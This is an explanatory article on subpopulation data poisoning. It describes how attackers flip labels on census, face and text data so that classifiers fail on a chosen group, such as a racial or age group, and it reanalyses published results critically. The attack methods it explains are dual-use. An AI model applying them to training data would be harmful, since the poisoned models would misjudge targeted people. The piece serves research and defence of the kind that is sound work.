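# How Data Poisoning Attacks Choose a Target Group: Learned Clusters and Semantic Attributes

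## How poisoning can be aimed at one group

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Most research on it aims either to make a model worse at everything or to make it fail on one particular input. A subpopulation attack instead aims to cause errors on one group of natural inputs, including members the attacker has never seen, while the model keeps working for everything else. The group could be women over 60, comments that mention a religion, or photographs that a neural network happens to treat alike.

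Jagielski, Hand and Oprea proposed the attack in a 2019 workshop paper, *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. In a longer paper with the same title, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) worked out the threat model and the wider set of experiments that later studies build on. A computer security conference published the longer paper in 2021.

### Learning from labelled examples

A classifier learns from examples that each pair an input, such as a photograph or a row of facts about a person, with a label, which is the answer the model should give. The model's parameters (its internal numbers) start out random or come from an earlier model. The training program runs a small batch of examples through the model, uses a formula called the loss to measure how far the answers are from the labels, and adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. It repeats this for thousands of batches.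 Afterwards the developer measures accuracy on a test set of examples that weren't used in training. The error rate is the share of those examples that the model gets wrong.

This procedure does not check the labels. A photograph of a cat labeled "dog" changes the parameters just as a correct example does, and with enough such photographs, the model learns the mistake. Developers rarely inspect every example, because the sets are too large and come from too many people. Jagielski and colleagues cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, whose training data came from web pages that at least three Reddit users had interacted with. Anyone with a few Reddit accounts could have contributed. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) point out that spam filters are similarly exposed, because they learn from emails that strangers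 send, and users' clicks often supply the labels.

Only a few real cases of poisoning exist. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists three in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning: Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, campaigns of millions of emails against Gmail's spam filter at about the same time, and a flood of near-identical ransomware samples sent to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. The VirusTotal case comes closest to a subpopulation attack because it made the system misclassify one family of ransomware. All three systems kept learning from new user data after release. NIST still judges poisoning hard to carry out in practice, because the attacker needs some control over the training process.

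### Four kinds of poisoning

An availability attack tries to lower a model's overall accuracy. In an early example that NIST describes, attackers added long runs of words from legitimate mail to spam messages, so the filter learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate mail. Such attacks are easy to notice because the standard performance figures drop.

A targeted attack aims at one or a few inputs that the attacker chose in advance. It barely changes overall accuracy, but its harm is limited to those inputs. Some targeted attacks have aimed at many inputs at once, which makes them harder to distinguish from subpopulation attacks. Jagielski and colleagues discuss an earlier attack on hand-picked pictures of green cars. Its designers never tested the poisoned model on other green cars, so it is unclear whether the attack affected green cars in general or only those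 pictures. A subpopulation attack counts as successful only if it works on unseen members of the group.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the model to react to a trigger. The first well-known version, from 2017, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The model then gave the attacker's chosen answer for any image with the patch. To use the backdoor, someone has to add the patch to an image after the model is deployed. In a subpopulation attack, the model gets the target group's ordinary photographs or forms wrong, so nobody has to alter them.

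| Attack | Inputs meant to fail | What the attacker must know about them | Change to the input at time of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | All | Nothing | None |
| Targeted | One or a few specific inputs | The exact inputs | None |
| Backdoor | Any input that carries the trigger | The trigger | Usually needed |
| Subpopulation | Natural inputs in one group | The rule that defines the group | None |

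The "usually" in the table covers a borderline case. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes semantic backdoors, whose trigger occurs naturally, such as a certain combination of words or a car in a rare colour, so nobody has to alter the input. A footnote in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes a hypothetical trigger that consists of a way of writing, so that the attack would hit users from one socio-economic group who share a habit of syntax. Such an attack could reasonably be called either a backdoor or a subpopulation attack. The two still differ mainly in their aim. A backdoor normally ties a trigger to an output the attacker chooses, while the basic subpopulation attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer.

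Reference works disagree on how to classify the attack. Rose and colleagues, like its inventors, place it between indiscriminate and targeted attacks. NIST and the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) classify it as targeted poisoning. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) divides attacks only into indiscriminate and targeted, and gives backdoors as its example of a targeted attack. In this literature, the target in "targeted poisoning" can therefore be a point, a trigger or a group.

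### What the attacker can do and know

The threat model in the 2021 conference paper assumes a fairly weak attacker who can only add points to the training set. This fits someone who scatters bad examples across the web and waits for a developer to collect them along with many good ones. The attacker cannot see the victim's training set or model parameters, and cannot change any input once the model is in use. The attacker must also keep the number of added points small, or the developer might notice.

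Despite these limits, the attacker has three advantages. The attacker has enough computing power to train a model comparable to the victim's. The attacker also knows the victim's loss function and architecture (the layout of the network), though Jagielski and colleagues drop the assumption about architecture in one experiment. Finally, the attacker has an auxiliary dataset of separate examples from the same distribution as the victim's training data, and uses these examples to plan the attack and construct the poison. NIST calls this kind of partial knowledge gray-box. The 2019 workshop paper assumed that the attacker had no information about the model or the training procedure, but it also allowed a large auxiliary dataset.

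The most generous of these assumptions is that the attacker has an auxiliary dataset. Jagielski and colleagues defend it by pointing to the many public datasets. In their experiments, though, they split a standard dataset into separate parts for the victim, the attacker and testing, so the attacker's data matched the victim's as closely as possible. In the experiments on photographs and film reviews, the attacker also had as many examples as the victim. An attacker using a public dataset that only resembles the victim's would probably do less damage than Jagielski and colleagues report.

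Most subpopulation experiments also assume that the attacker controls the labels. In malware detection, anyone can submit a file, but antivirus tools or other outside methods label it, so an attacker could not use the simple method from those experiments.

### Filter functions and the two kinds of damage

To target a group, the attacker needs a filter function, F, that returns 1 for any input in the group and 0 for any other. Jagielski, Hand and Oprea give an example for census-style data, in which F(x) = 1 if the race field is "black" and the gender field is "male". Because F is defined for all possible inputs, it also identifies group members who appear long after the attack.

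The attack is an ordinary targeted attack if the filter function F selects a single input, and an availability attack if F selects every input.

Two quantities measure the outcome. Write f for the model that the learning algorithm produces from the clean training set alone, and g for the model that it produces from the clean set and the poison points together. The target damage is

$$\Pr[\,g(x)\neq y \mid F(x)=1\,]\;-\;\Pr[\,f(x)\neq y \mid F(x)=1\,]$$

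and the collateral damage is

$$\Pr[\,g(x)\neq y \mid F(x)=0\,]\;-\;\Pr[\,f(x)\neq y \mid F(x)=0\,]$$

Here x is an input with correct label y, drawn at random from the same distribution as the data, and Pr is the probability that a model gets it wrong. The vertical bar means "given that", so the first formula covers only members of the group and the second covers only inputs outside it. Target damage is the poisoned model's error rate on the group minus the clean model's. Collateral damage is the same difference for inputs outside the group. Researchers estimate both on the test set. The attacker wants target damage to be large and collateral damage to be close to zero.

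Some filter functions select groups that an attack cannot target without affecting other points. Suppose a model can only separate two classes with a straight line. Moving the line slightly can misclassify a small group at the edge of a class, but any line that misclassifies a group in the middle will also misclassify many of its neighbours. Jagielski and colleagues therefore consider the choice of filter function as important as the choice of poison points.

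### Label flipping and the poisoning ratio

The simplest way to make the poison is label flipping, which pairs ordinary inputs with a wrong label. The attacker takes examples with F(x) = 1 from the auxiliary dataset, replaces their labels with a wrong one, and gets the results into the victim's training set. When there are more than two classes, Jagielski and colleagues use a single wrong label for the whole group, choosing the one that gives the highest loss. The method works equally for images, text and tables.

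Label flipping is a baseline, and stronger methods exist. For images, an attacker can also adjust the pixels of the poison points to increase their effect. Rose and colleagues call random label flipping relatively weak and use attacks that compute poison points to steer the model towards a chosen faulty model. A group that withstands label flipping may still be vulnerable to these stronger attacks.

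The size of the attack is usually given as the poisoning ratio, α, which is the number of poison points divided by the number of clean training points in the target group. In an invented example, a developer has 10,000 training points, of which 120 belong to the target group. At α = 1, the attacker adds 120 mislabelled members of the group, so the training set grows to 10,120 points and half of the group's 240 points have a wrong label. The poison lowers the model's accuracy from 90% to 55% on the group and from 85.0% to 84.2% elsewhere. The target damage is therefore 35 percentage points and the collateral damage is 0.8 points.

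In a test set of 10,000 inputs with the same make-up, the attack causes 42 extra errors inside the group (35% of 120) and about 79 outside it (0.8% of 9,880). Most of the extra errors therefore affect people the attacker did not target, although each of them faces a far smaller risk. Overall accuracy drops from about 85.1% to 83.9%, and a developer who looks only at that figure might attribute the drop to chance. Error rates are also harder to measure precisely for small groups. A test set of 2,000 inputs would contain about 24 members of this group, so each error would change the group's error rate by about four points.

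The attacker in this example cannot know that the group has exactly 120 members in the training set and must estimate the number from the auxiliary dataset. In the 2019 experiments, Jagielski, Hand and Oprea counted the members in the victim's data, but only to compare attacks of equal relative strength.

The same α can also describe different attacks. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) study an attacker who flips labels already in the training set instead of adding points. They define α as the ratio of poisoned points to clean points remaining in the group, so the attacker flips α/(1 + α) of its members. The two versions compare as follows for the group of 120.

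| α | Points added | Correct labels left in the group | Labels flipped in place | Correct labels left in the group | Share of wrong labels, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 120 | 40 | 80 | one third |
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 60 | 60 | one half |
| 2 | 240 | 120 | 80 | 40 | two thirds |

Flipping labels in place changes fewer points and removes correct examples, but the attacker must be able to edit the victim's own data. The proportion of wrong labels within the group is the same in both versions, so results at equal α are roughly comparable.

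Rose and colleagues instead fix the result, at least 50% of the group misclassified, and look for the smallest set of poison points that achieves it. They then divide the number of points in that set by the size of the whole clean training set. The invented attack uses poison points equal to 1.2% of the clean training set, but it fails by this standard because it raises the group's error rate only to 45%.

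### Distance inside a network

A filter function can also define the group as all inputs within some distance of a certain point. For images, distance between raw inputs is a poor measure of similarity, since two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel. Distance in a learned feature space is a better measure.

A neural network passes each input through a series of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers. The numbers from a given layer can be used as coordinates, so that each input is a point in a space. Google's introductory course page *Embeddings* shows a small food-recommendation network that turns "hot dog" into the three numbers 2.98, −0.75 and 0. Training arranges this space so that similar examples end up close together.

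"Similar" here means similar for the network's task. In Google's example, cereal and an egg-and-bacon sandwich may be close together in a network that separates breakfasts from dinners, but far apart in one that separates vegetarian food from the rest. The individual coordinates seldom correspond to anything a person could name. The attacker in the 2021 threat model cannot look inside the victim's network, so they must get the coordinates from a network they train on the auxiliary dataset, and hope that it arranges inputs in much the same way as the victim's.

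The experiments use k-means clustering to divide such a space into groups. The user chooses a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm starts with k provisional centres. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its assigned points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 can be clustered with k = 2 and starting centres at 1 and 2. In the first round, only the number 1 is assigned to the first centre, and the second centre moves to 7.6, the average of the other five numbers. In the second round, 1, 2 and 3 are nearer to the first centre, so the centres move to 2 and 11 and stay there.

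The finished centres work as a filter function because each new input is assigned to the nearest one. A new number 4, for example, would join the low group. The method has known weaknesses. Different starting centres can produce different clusters, the user has to choose k, and every input is assigned to a cluster even if it fits none of them well.

### Two ways to define the group

An attacker can therefore define the target in two ways. The first is as an attribute group, which has named properties. For example, to target women over 60, the attacker uses a filter function that checks gender and age. Jagielski and colleagues call this procedure FeatureMatch. It requires annotations that record each example's properties, at least for the auxiliary dataset. The victim's model does not need them. An attacker who knows people's ages can choose the poison by age even if the victim's network predicts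 gender from photographs alone.

A clustering algorithm produces cluster groups, which have no names in advance. The matching procedure, ClusterMatch, needs no annotations, but the attacker cannot directly choose the group's members. An attacker can also combine clustering with a semantic goal. Jagielski and colleagues imagine someone who wants a self-driving car to misread street signs, runs the clustering, and then picks a cluster of signs that looks easy to attack.

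Attribute groups and cluster groups both meet the 2021 paper's formal definition of a subpopulation, which is a set of inputs that are close to each other under some distance function. For attribute groups, the distance is 0 between two members of the same group and 1 between members of different groups. This distance comes only from the attacker's annotations, so photographs of women over 60, for example, may not be close together in a network's learned feature space. The inputs in a cluster group, by contrast, are already close together in the feature space of at least the attacker's own network.

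The choice between the two definitions affects three things. The first is damage, meaning how far the error rate rises on the group, and how little it rises elsewhere, for a given number of poison points. The second is how well the group matches what a real attacker would want to target, since someone with a grudge against a religion or a commercial rival gains little from errors on an arbitrary region of feature space. The third is whether the attack survives defences. The developer may find and remove the poison, or may notice the failure by checking accuracy group by group, which works only if the developer thought of the group beforehand.

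## Census income records: attributes and clusters compared on the same data

An experimenter can compare damage directly by building both kinds of group from the same records and poisoning them in the same way. Jagielski and colleagues first did this in their 2019 workshop paper, using UCI Adult, a standard dataset of US census records. Each row describes one person by attributes such as age, occupation, education, race and gender, and the label records whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The workshop was about AI in financial services, where lenders can use a model that estimates income.

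Most people in the Adult dataset earn less than $50,000, so records were discarded until the two income classes were equal in size. That left 7,841 training records each for the victim and the attacker's auxiliary dataset, and 7,692 for testing. Three columns were dropped, and each remaining categorical column was split into separate columns of zeros and ones, which gave 57 columns in total. The victim's model, a small neural network with ten hidden units, reached 83.5% accuracy without poison, compared with 50% for guessing.

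### Building the groups

In FeatureMatch, the attacker picks some columns and lists the allowed values for each. If S is the set of chosen columns and V_i is the list of allowed values in column i, the filter function is

$$F(x)=1 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad x_i \in V_i \ \text{ for every } i \in S$$

The 2019 experiment used race, gender and education, and tried every combination of their values that occurred in the attacker's data, such as Black women who finished high school. The annotations that FeatureMatch needs are already columns in Adult, which removes the method's main drawback.

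For ClusterMatch, the attacker runs k-means on the auxiliary dataset with k = 100, and each of the resulting clusters is a possible target.

Jagielski and colleagues then discarded groups with fewer than 10 members in the attacker's data, which were too small to draw conclusions from, and groups with more than 100, because poisoning a large group takes more points and is easier to notice. This left 35 attribute groups and 31 cluster groups. The upper limit removes the most common combinations of attributes, which almost certainly include white men with a high-school diploma. The experiment therefore compares clusters only with fairly rare combinations, but a real attacker may well want to target a common one.

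For each group they ran six attacks, with α rising from 1/3 to 2 in steps of 1/3. Each poison point was a real record from the attacker's data with its label reversed, so a high earner was labeled a low earner and vice versa. When the attacker's data held too few members of the group, they reused records. The two datasets were equal in size, so at α = 2 a typical poison record must have appeared about twice. A developer who deleted exact duplicates would have removed roughly half of the poison in the largest attacks.

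### The 2019 results

At α = 1, the most damaged attribute group lost 24.4 percentage points of accuracy and the most damaged cluster lost 66.7. Clusters were damaged more than attribute groups at every attack size, whether the comparison uses the most damaged group, the top three or the top six. The table gives target damage in percentage points, averaged over three training runs.

| Groups | α = 1/3 | α = 1 | α = 5/3 | α = 2 | Highest collateral damage |
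|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top attribute group | 13.7 | 24.4 | 46.7 | 44.4 | 0.9 |
| Top cluster group | 36.4 | 66.7 | 92.3 | 66.7 | 3.1 |
| Top six attribute groups, average | 9.4 | 16.9 | 22.5 | 24.5 | 1.4 |
| Top six cluster groups, average | 31.0 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 39.8 | 2.4 |

The most severe result on Adult, a 92.3-point drop in accuracy, occurred on a cluster with 47 members in the training set. The clean model classified every test member of this cluster correctly. After the attack added 78 poison points, just under 1% of the training set, accuracy on the cluster fell to 7.74%. The attack used about five poison points for every three cluster members, so this is not an α = 1 result.

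Accuracy on a smaller cluster, with 16 members, fell to 39.22% after only 10 poison points. Jagielski and colleagues give the starting accuracy as 100% in their text but 82.35% in their table, so the drop was either 61 or 43 percentage points. Accuracy on two other clusters, with 30 and 26 members, fell from 100% to 63.63% and 56.67%, respectively.

Attacks on clusters caused more collateral damage. A 3.1-point rise in error over more than 7,600 test records is over 230 extra errors outside the cluster, more than the few dozen test records in a cluster of this size. Attacking the top attribute group raised error outside the group by at most 0.9 points, or about 70 extra errors. An attacker who mostly wants to stay unnoticed might do better with the smaller attack on the attribute group.

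Five of the six most damaged attribute groups consist of white men with little education, and the sixth consists of white women with the highest level of education. The poisoned model predicted higher incomes for the men and lower incomes for the women. Jagielski and colleagues read this as a sign that the attack exploits an existing bias in the data towards white men and against women.

A more ordinary explanation would produce much the same list. Men with little education mostly earn less than $50,000, and women with advanced degrees more often earn above it, so reversing the labels pushes the two groups in opposite directions regardless of bias. White people are also the largest racial group in Adult, so subgroups of White people with unusual education levels are the most likely to reach ten members. The list alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

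The Adult results show that target damage counts errors equally whether they help or hurt the people misclassified. If a bank used the poisoned model to decide on loans, the errors would help the men, who would look richer than they are, and hurt the women, who would look poorer. An attacker who wants to harm a group needs errors that hurt its members, and only some of the damage measured on Adult is of that kind.

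### The 2021 results

Jagielski and colleagues repeated the comparison in the 2021 conference paper. They kept the three attributes, the 100 clusters and the size limits, and again used a network with a single hidden layer. The main change was that all poison points for a group now had the same label, whereas in 2019 each had the opposite of its original label.

| Groups | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
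|---|---|---|---|
| Worst attribute group | 31.1 | 46.7 | 25.0 |
| Worst cluster group | 33.3 | 37.5 | 66.7 |
| Worst five attribute groups, average | 14.3 | 21.0 | 19.5 |
| Worst five cluster groups, average | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 |
| Worst ten attribute groups, average | 10.3 | 14.8 | 16.0 |
| Worst ten cluster groups, average | 12.1 | 24.0 | 22.4 |

On average, clusters again lost more points than attribute groups, though the gap was smaller than in 2019. The results for the worst-hit groups are less consistent. At α = 1, the worst attribute group lost 46.7 points and the worst cluster 37.5. In their discussion, Jagielski and colleagues compare the procedures at α = 2, where the worst cluster lost 66.7 points and the worst attribute group 25.0, and conclude that ClusterMatch is nearly always more effective.

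The exception comes from one unusual attribute group, which lost 46.7 points. The five worst attribute groups lost an average of 21.0 points, so the other four averaged about 14.6. Among the five worst clusters, the four other than the worst averaged 33.5. An attacker choosing freely among the five worst groups of each kind would still usually do better with a cluster.

The advantage of clusters shrinks further down the ranking. The averages for the worst five and worst ten groups imply that, at α = 1, those ranked sixth to tenth average about 13.7 points for clusters and 8.6 for attribute groups. At α = 2 the order reverses, with about 8.1 points for clusters and 12.5 for attribute groups. The advantage of clusters on Adult therefore comes mainly from a handful of very vulnerable ones.

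Jagielski and colleagues give one figure for collateral damage on Adult, an average of 1.4 points over the worst five groups at α = 1, and don't report attributes and clusters separately. The 2019 figures are therefore the only direct comparison of collateral damage on these records.

Accuracy for one named group, Black women who finished high school, fell from 91.4% to 76.7% at α = 2. This 14.7-point loss is much smaller than the headline figures, but it affects a group that someone might actually want to harm.

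### Ranking the groups after the attack

Both experiments attacked every eligible group, measured the damage and reported the groups that suffered most, ranking them again for each attack size. In the 2019 experiment, the worst-hit cluster at α = 1/3 had 30 members, while the worst-hit at α = 5/3 was the cluster of 47. This procedure shows how bad an attack can get, but it is a poor guide to how an attack would affect a group chosen beforehand. Rose and colleagues similarly object that the early experiments covered only a few selected groups.

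Ranking groups by measured damage also favors groups where the attack did well by chance. Suppose an attack truly misleads 15% of every group, and there are 35 groups with 15 test members each. By chance alone, the top group will usually have five or six misled members, so its measured damage will be 33 or 40 points, more than double the true value. Training the model three times and averaging the results doesn't fix this, because the same 15 people are in the test set each time.

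The same inflation affects attribute groups and clusters, and the number of candidates was similar (35 and 31). Luck can therefore explain part of why the 2019 figures are so high, but it is unlikely to explain why the top six clusters averaged 42.7 points and the top six attribute groups 16.9. The comparison between single top groups is much weaker evidence, because its result reversed between two similar experiments. At α = 1, the top attribute group's damage rose from 24.4 points in 2019 to 46.7 in 2021, while the top cluster's fell from 66.7 to 37.5. The change of poison labels may account for some of this reversal.

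The ranking matters most to an attacker who is willing to target any group. This attacker can test the attack on a model trained on the auxiliary dataset, then choose the group it damages most. The top rows of the tables are relevant here if the test predicts what happens to the victim's model. For an attacker who wants to harm one particular group, the damage to a typical group is more useful, but neither table gives an average over all 35 attribute groups or all 31 clusters.

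One remedy is to choose the target groups at random, as *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) did with 20 groups from Adult. It compared the subpopulation attack on these groups with Savage, a system that searches for the most harmful way to corrupt a dataset. Savage consistently found corruption that did more harm to the target group, and the most harmful corruption was not always inside that group. The attribute and cluster procedures used on Adult both take all their poison from inside the group, so their figures probably understate what a stronger attacker could do. The 2025 experiments do not rank attributes against clusters.

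### How few people the figures rest on

The groups are small even before ranking. Among the top six of each kind in 2019, the median group had 39 members in the training set and the smallest had 11. The test set was about as large as the training set, so most groups had a similar number of members in it.

Some of the percentages suggest likely counts. The worst attribute group at α = 1 in 2021 fell from 80% accuracy to 33.3%, which would fit a drop from 12 to 5 correct answers out of 15. The worst cluster fell from 87.5% to 50%, which would fit a drop from 7 to 4 out of 8. Larger groups could produce the same percentages, but if the counts were this low, one more error in the cluster would have raised its damage to 50 points and removed the exception.

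The result for the 47-member cluster from 2019 is more reliable. Its accuracy of 7.74% over three runs is consistent with 13 correct answers out of 168, or 56 test members per run, and sampling chance can't explain a drop from 56 correct answers to four or five. But at α = 2, no cluster lost more than 66.7 points, so the damage to this one fell by at least 25 points when the attacker added more poison.

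Jagielski and colleagues noticed the same kind of reversal in 2021 and attributed it to how neural networks train. A network's loss has many low points, and a slight change in the training set can make training settle in a different one. With simpler models whose loss has a single low point, adding poison never reduced the damage. That supports their explanation, although in a group of 15 people a small change in the model can also shift the error rate a lot.

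People who check models for unfairness have the same difficulty. According to *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022), common summary measures ignore sampling noise, so they exaggerate the differences between groups and can show a gap where the model performs equally well for everyone. The exaggeration is worst when some groups are very small. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) also identifies small samples as the main obstacle to measuring performance on combinations of attributes, such as race and gender. It offers a method that gives reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations. Neither Adult experiment used such a correction, and their tables give no margins of error.

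### Which space the clusters came from

For the 2019 result, Jagielski and colleagues ran k-means directly on the auxiliary table, which grouped people with similar census entries. They did not use a neural network to form the groups, so the result is not evidence about learned feature spaces.

The paper doesn't mention rescaling the columns before running k-means, which matters a great deal because k-means groups records by distance. Two people who differ in both race and gender are 2 units apart in the columns of zeros and ones, while two people whose capital gains differ by $1,000 are 1,000 units apart in that column. Without rescaling, many of the clusters would mainly group people by capital gains. Clusters with large gains would be far from other records, and their labels would be almost uniform because nearly everyone with large gains has a high income. Both properties should make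 a group easy to poison. The lack of rescaling is a guess, but it would fit the perfect clean accuracy of three of the clusters. It would also mean that the most vulnerable clusters were in effect groups defined by capital gains, an attribute not used to define the attribute groups.

The 2021 conference paper is less clear about which representation of the Adult data was clustered. In its general method, the attacker takes each input's coordinates from a layer of a neural network, shortens them with principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions in which the data vary most, and then clusters the results. In course slides at Northeastern University, Oprea also defines ClusterMatch as clustering in the network's last layer. For Adult, though, Jagielski and colleagues say only that they used k-means. They tested the choice of layer on photographs, where attacks on clusters from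 inside the network did more damage than attacks on clusters of raw inputs.

The Adult results therefore support only the claim that groups of records that lie close together in some space were, at their most vulnerable, easier to poison than groups that share a race, gender and education level. They don't establish whether the space has to be a learned one.

### Groups that contain both labels

Neither procedure uses labels to form groups. An attribute group such as "white women with a master's degree" will include people with incomes above and below $50,000, and a cluster may too. This limits what the 2021 attack can achieve, because all of its poison points have the same label.

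Suppose a hypothetical group is 70% low earners and 30% high earners, and the attacker adds copies of its members, all labelled "high". If the attack succeeds completely, the model predicts "high" for everyone in the group. Those predictions are wrong for only the low earners, so the error rate is 70%. In a group with 95% low earners, the same success would give an error rate of 95%.

The gap in target damage is wider still, because the clean model also makes more mistakes on the mixed group. Suppose that it can't tell the members of a group apart and gives them all the majority answer. Its error rate is then 30% on the first group and 5% on the second. Complete success therefore causes 70 − 30 = 40 points of target damage in the mixed group and 95 − 5 = 90 points in the nearly uniform one. In general, if a share p of the group has the majority label, the most that the attack can do to such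 a model is

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

A clean model that can separate high from low earners inside the group starts with fewer errors, so poisoning can do more damage. But the poison still doesn't train the model to misclassify the 30%.

The majority label is easier to flip in the mixed group. With 100 clean members and α = 1, the 70/30 group ends up with 70 "low" labels and 130 "high" ones, while the 95/5 group has 95 and 105, a bare "high" majority. A small attack may therefore affect the mixed group more, but a large one affects the uniform group far more.

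The 2019 method instead reverses each record's own label. In the 70/30 group at α = 1, it adds 70 "high" labels and 30 "low" ones, bringing the total to 100 of each. It produces the same tie in the 95/5 group. If the model can distinguish the group's "high" members from its "low" ones, the method could in principle make it wrong about all of them, but the model would have to learn the reverse of the true rule for this one group. The two years' results therefore do not quite measure the same attack.

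This affects the comparison because the papers don't report how mixed each group was. If k-means produced more uniform groups than race, gender and education did, clusters would show more damage for that reason alone. In the 2021 paper, Jagielski and colleagues observe that no group on any of their datasets fell to 0% accuracy, even at α = 2, and take this as a sign that models don't always treat a group as a unit. Mixed groups could also explain the result, because a model that treated such a group as a unit, giving everyone the same answer, would still be right for some of them.

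Later experiments on Adult removed the problem by also selecting records by label. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020), divided the records into 20 clusters and kept only the members who earned $50,000 or less, so an attack succeeded completely when the model classified all of them as high earners. Rose and colleagues did the same with attribute groups in their much larger 2023 tests. Selecting by label changes the target slightly. The attacker targets only the low earners among women with a college degree, for example, and has to know each person's true income label to tell who belongs to the group.

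## Photographs and film reviews: clusters in a network's learned feature space

The census experiments could not show whether a vulnerable cluster has to come from a learned feature space. Photographs and text allow a better test because a network converts them into features very unlike the raw input, and an experimenter can cluster the data before or after that conversion. In the 2021 conference paper, Jagielski and colleagues clustered photographs both ways. They used three datasets: CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as ships, dogs and trucks), UTKFace (faces annotated with age, race and gender), and IMDB film reviews labelled positive or negative.

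Their networks were standard research models of the time. The larger ones were VGG-16, a 2014 image network with 134 million parameters, and BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. These results come from an older generation of networks. The leading models of 2026 are far larger, and their developers train them differently.

### Building the clusters

The attacker first trains a surrogate, a stand-in for the victim's network with the same architecture, on the auxiliary dataset. The attacker then runs each auxiliary photograph through the surrogate and records the output of one layer, which is a long list of numbers. Principal component analysis shortens the lists, and k-means divides the results into 100 clusters. A new photograph goes through the same steps before the filter function assigns it to a cluster. The attacker again poisons the data by flipping labels, using a single wrong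 label for the whole cluster.

The attack relies on the surrogate arranging photographs much as the victim's network does, and some of the experiments almost guaranteed this. The smaller UTKFace model is a copy of VGG-16 already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. The developer retrains only its last layer, about 8,000 parameters, to tell men from women. The earlier layers stay as published, so they turn a given face into the same numbers for the attacker and the victim. In the larger versions, the developer retrains every layer, but both sides still start from the same published network. Only the small CIFAR-10 network, called Conv, starts from random parameters, so the two feature spaces can differ more.

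Jagielski and colleagues tried 50, 100, 200 and 400 clusters on CIFAR-10 and found no great difference in damage. They warn that very large clusters could make the drop in overall accuracy noticeable. With 400 clusters, some had no members in the test set.

### From raw pixels to the last layer

To test learned feature spaces, Jagielski and colleagues clustered the photographs at six depths in Conv, each time reducing a photograph's representation to ten numbers. Clusters of raw pixels were the least vulnerable, with target damage averaging 18.7 percentage points over the five worst-hit clusters. For clusters from the last layer, the average was 32.7 points, the same as in the main results for α = 1. Jagielski and colleagues report that damage rose with depth, and they used late-layer clusters in the experiments that followed.

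An invented example shows why depth could matter. The victim has 25,000 training images and an average cluster contains 250 of them, so at α = 1 the attacker adds 250 poison images. If the cluster comes from the last layer, the poison images sit among an equal number of clean members. If it comes from raw pixels, the network may scatter its members over 50 regions of feature space, each holding 500 clean images. Each region then receives five poison images, which the 500 clean ones easily outweigh. The poisoning ratio α is the same in both cases because it counts only the clean images in the cluster, not others that the network treats as similar.

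Shared labels could also explain why the attack does more damage to last-layer clusters. By the last layer, a trained network has largely separated the ten classes, so most clusters there should contain images of a single class. A cluster of raw pixels may instead group dark images on light backgrounds, whether they show birds or trucks. Images in a last-layer cluster are therefore both closer together and more likely to share a label, and this test can't separate the two effects. It does show, as the Adult results could not, that the same attack on the same data does more damage when the groups come from the network's learned features.

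### Faces: both definitions on the same photographs

Jagielski and colleagues tried both definitions on only one of the three datasets, UTKFace. They removed children under 15 and divided the remaining 20,054 photographs into 7,000 for the victim, 7,000 for the attacker and 6,054 for testing. The attribute groups combine race with one of four age bands (15–30, 30–45, 45–60 and over 60). They used the small model, which had 84.6% accuracy before the attack. The table gives target damage in percentage points.

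| Groups | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst attribute group | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Worst cluster | 22.2 | 22.2 | 55.6 |
| Worst five attribute groups, average | 9.4 | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| Worst five clusters, average | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 |
| Worst ten attribute groups, average | 5.4 | 8.6 | 14.4 |
| Worst ten clusters, average | 7.3 | 12.8 | 29.4 |

Over the worst five groups, ClusterMatch and FeatureMatch are about equally effective until the attacker adds twice as many poison points as the group has clean ones. At that size, ClusterMatch is much more effective. The paper's summary, that ClusterMatch tends to outperform FeatureMatch, fits the largest attack much better than the smaller ones.

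The attack did the most damage to the attribute group of people over 60 in the dataset's "Other" category, which covers Latino and Middle Eastern people. The model's accuracy on this group fell from 100% to 60%. The drop was exactly 40 points at all three ratios, which suggests a tiny test group, perhaps five people, two of whom the model misclassified after the attack. Accuracy fell by 15.2 points on white people aged 30 to 45, who should form a much larger group.

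Some of the clusters' lead comes from having more candidates to choose from. Five racial categories and four age bands give at most 20 attribute groups, compared with 100 clusters. The worst ten are therefore at least half of the attribute groups but only a tenth of the clusters.

Clusters probably have an advantage here too because of the labels. The model predicts gender, and the attribute groups combine race and age, so most of them must contain both men and women. As with the mixed census groups, this limits the damage a single poison label can do. In an evenly split group, it can raise the error rate to about 50%, and the model was already wrong about roughly 15% of faces, so the attack can add at most about 35 points. The examples in Jagielski and colleagues' paper suggest that many clusters consist mostly of one gender, so an attack on them can add much more error. Adding gender to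 the attribute groups would have made the comparison fairer.

Clusters, however, take fewer poison points to attack because they are smaller. The 7,000 training faces average 350 per attribute group and 70 per cluster, so at α = 2 the attacker needs about 700 poison points for an average attribute group and 140 for an average cluster. For an attacker who can add only a fixed number of photographs, clusters would be more attractive than the table suggests. It is hard to say how much more, because the paper doesn't give the sizes of the attribute groups where the attack did the most damage.

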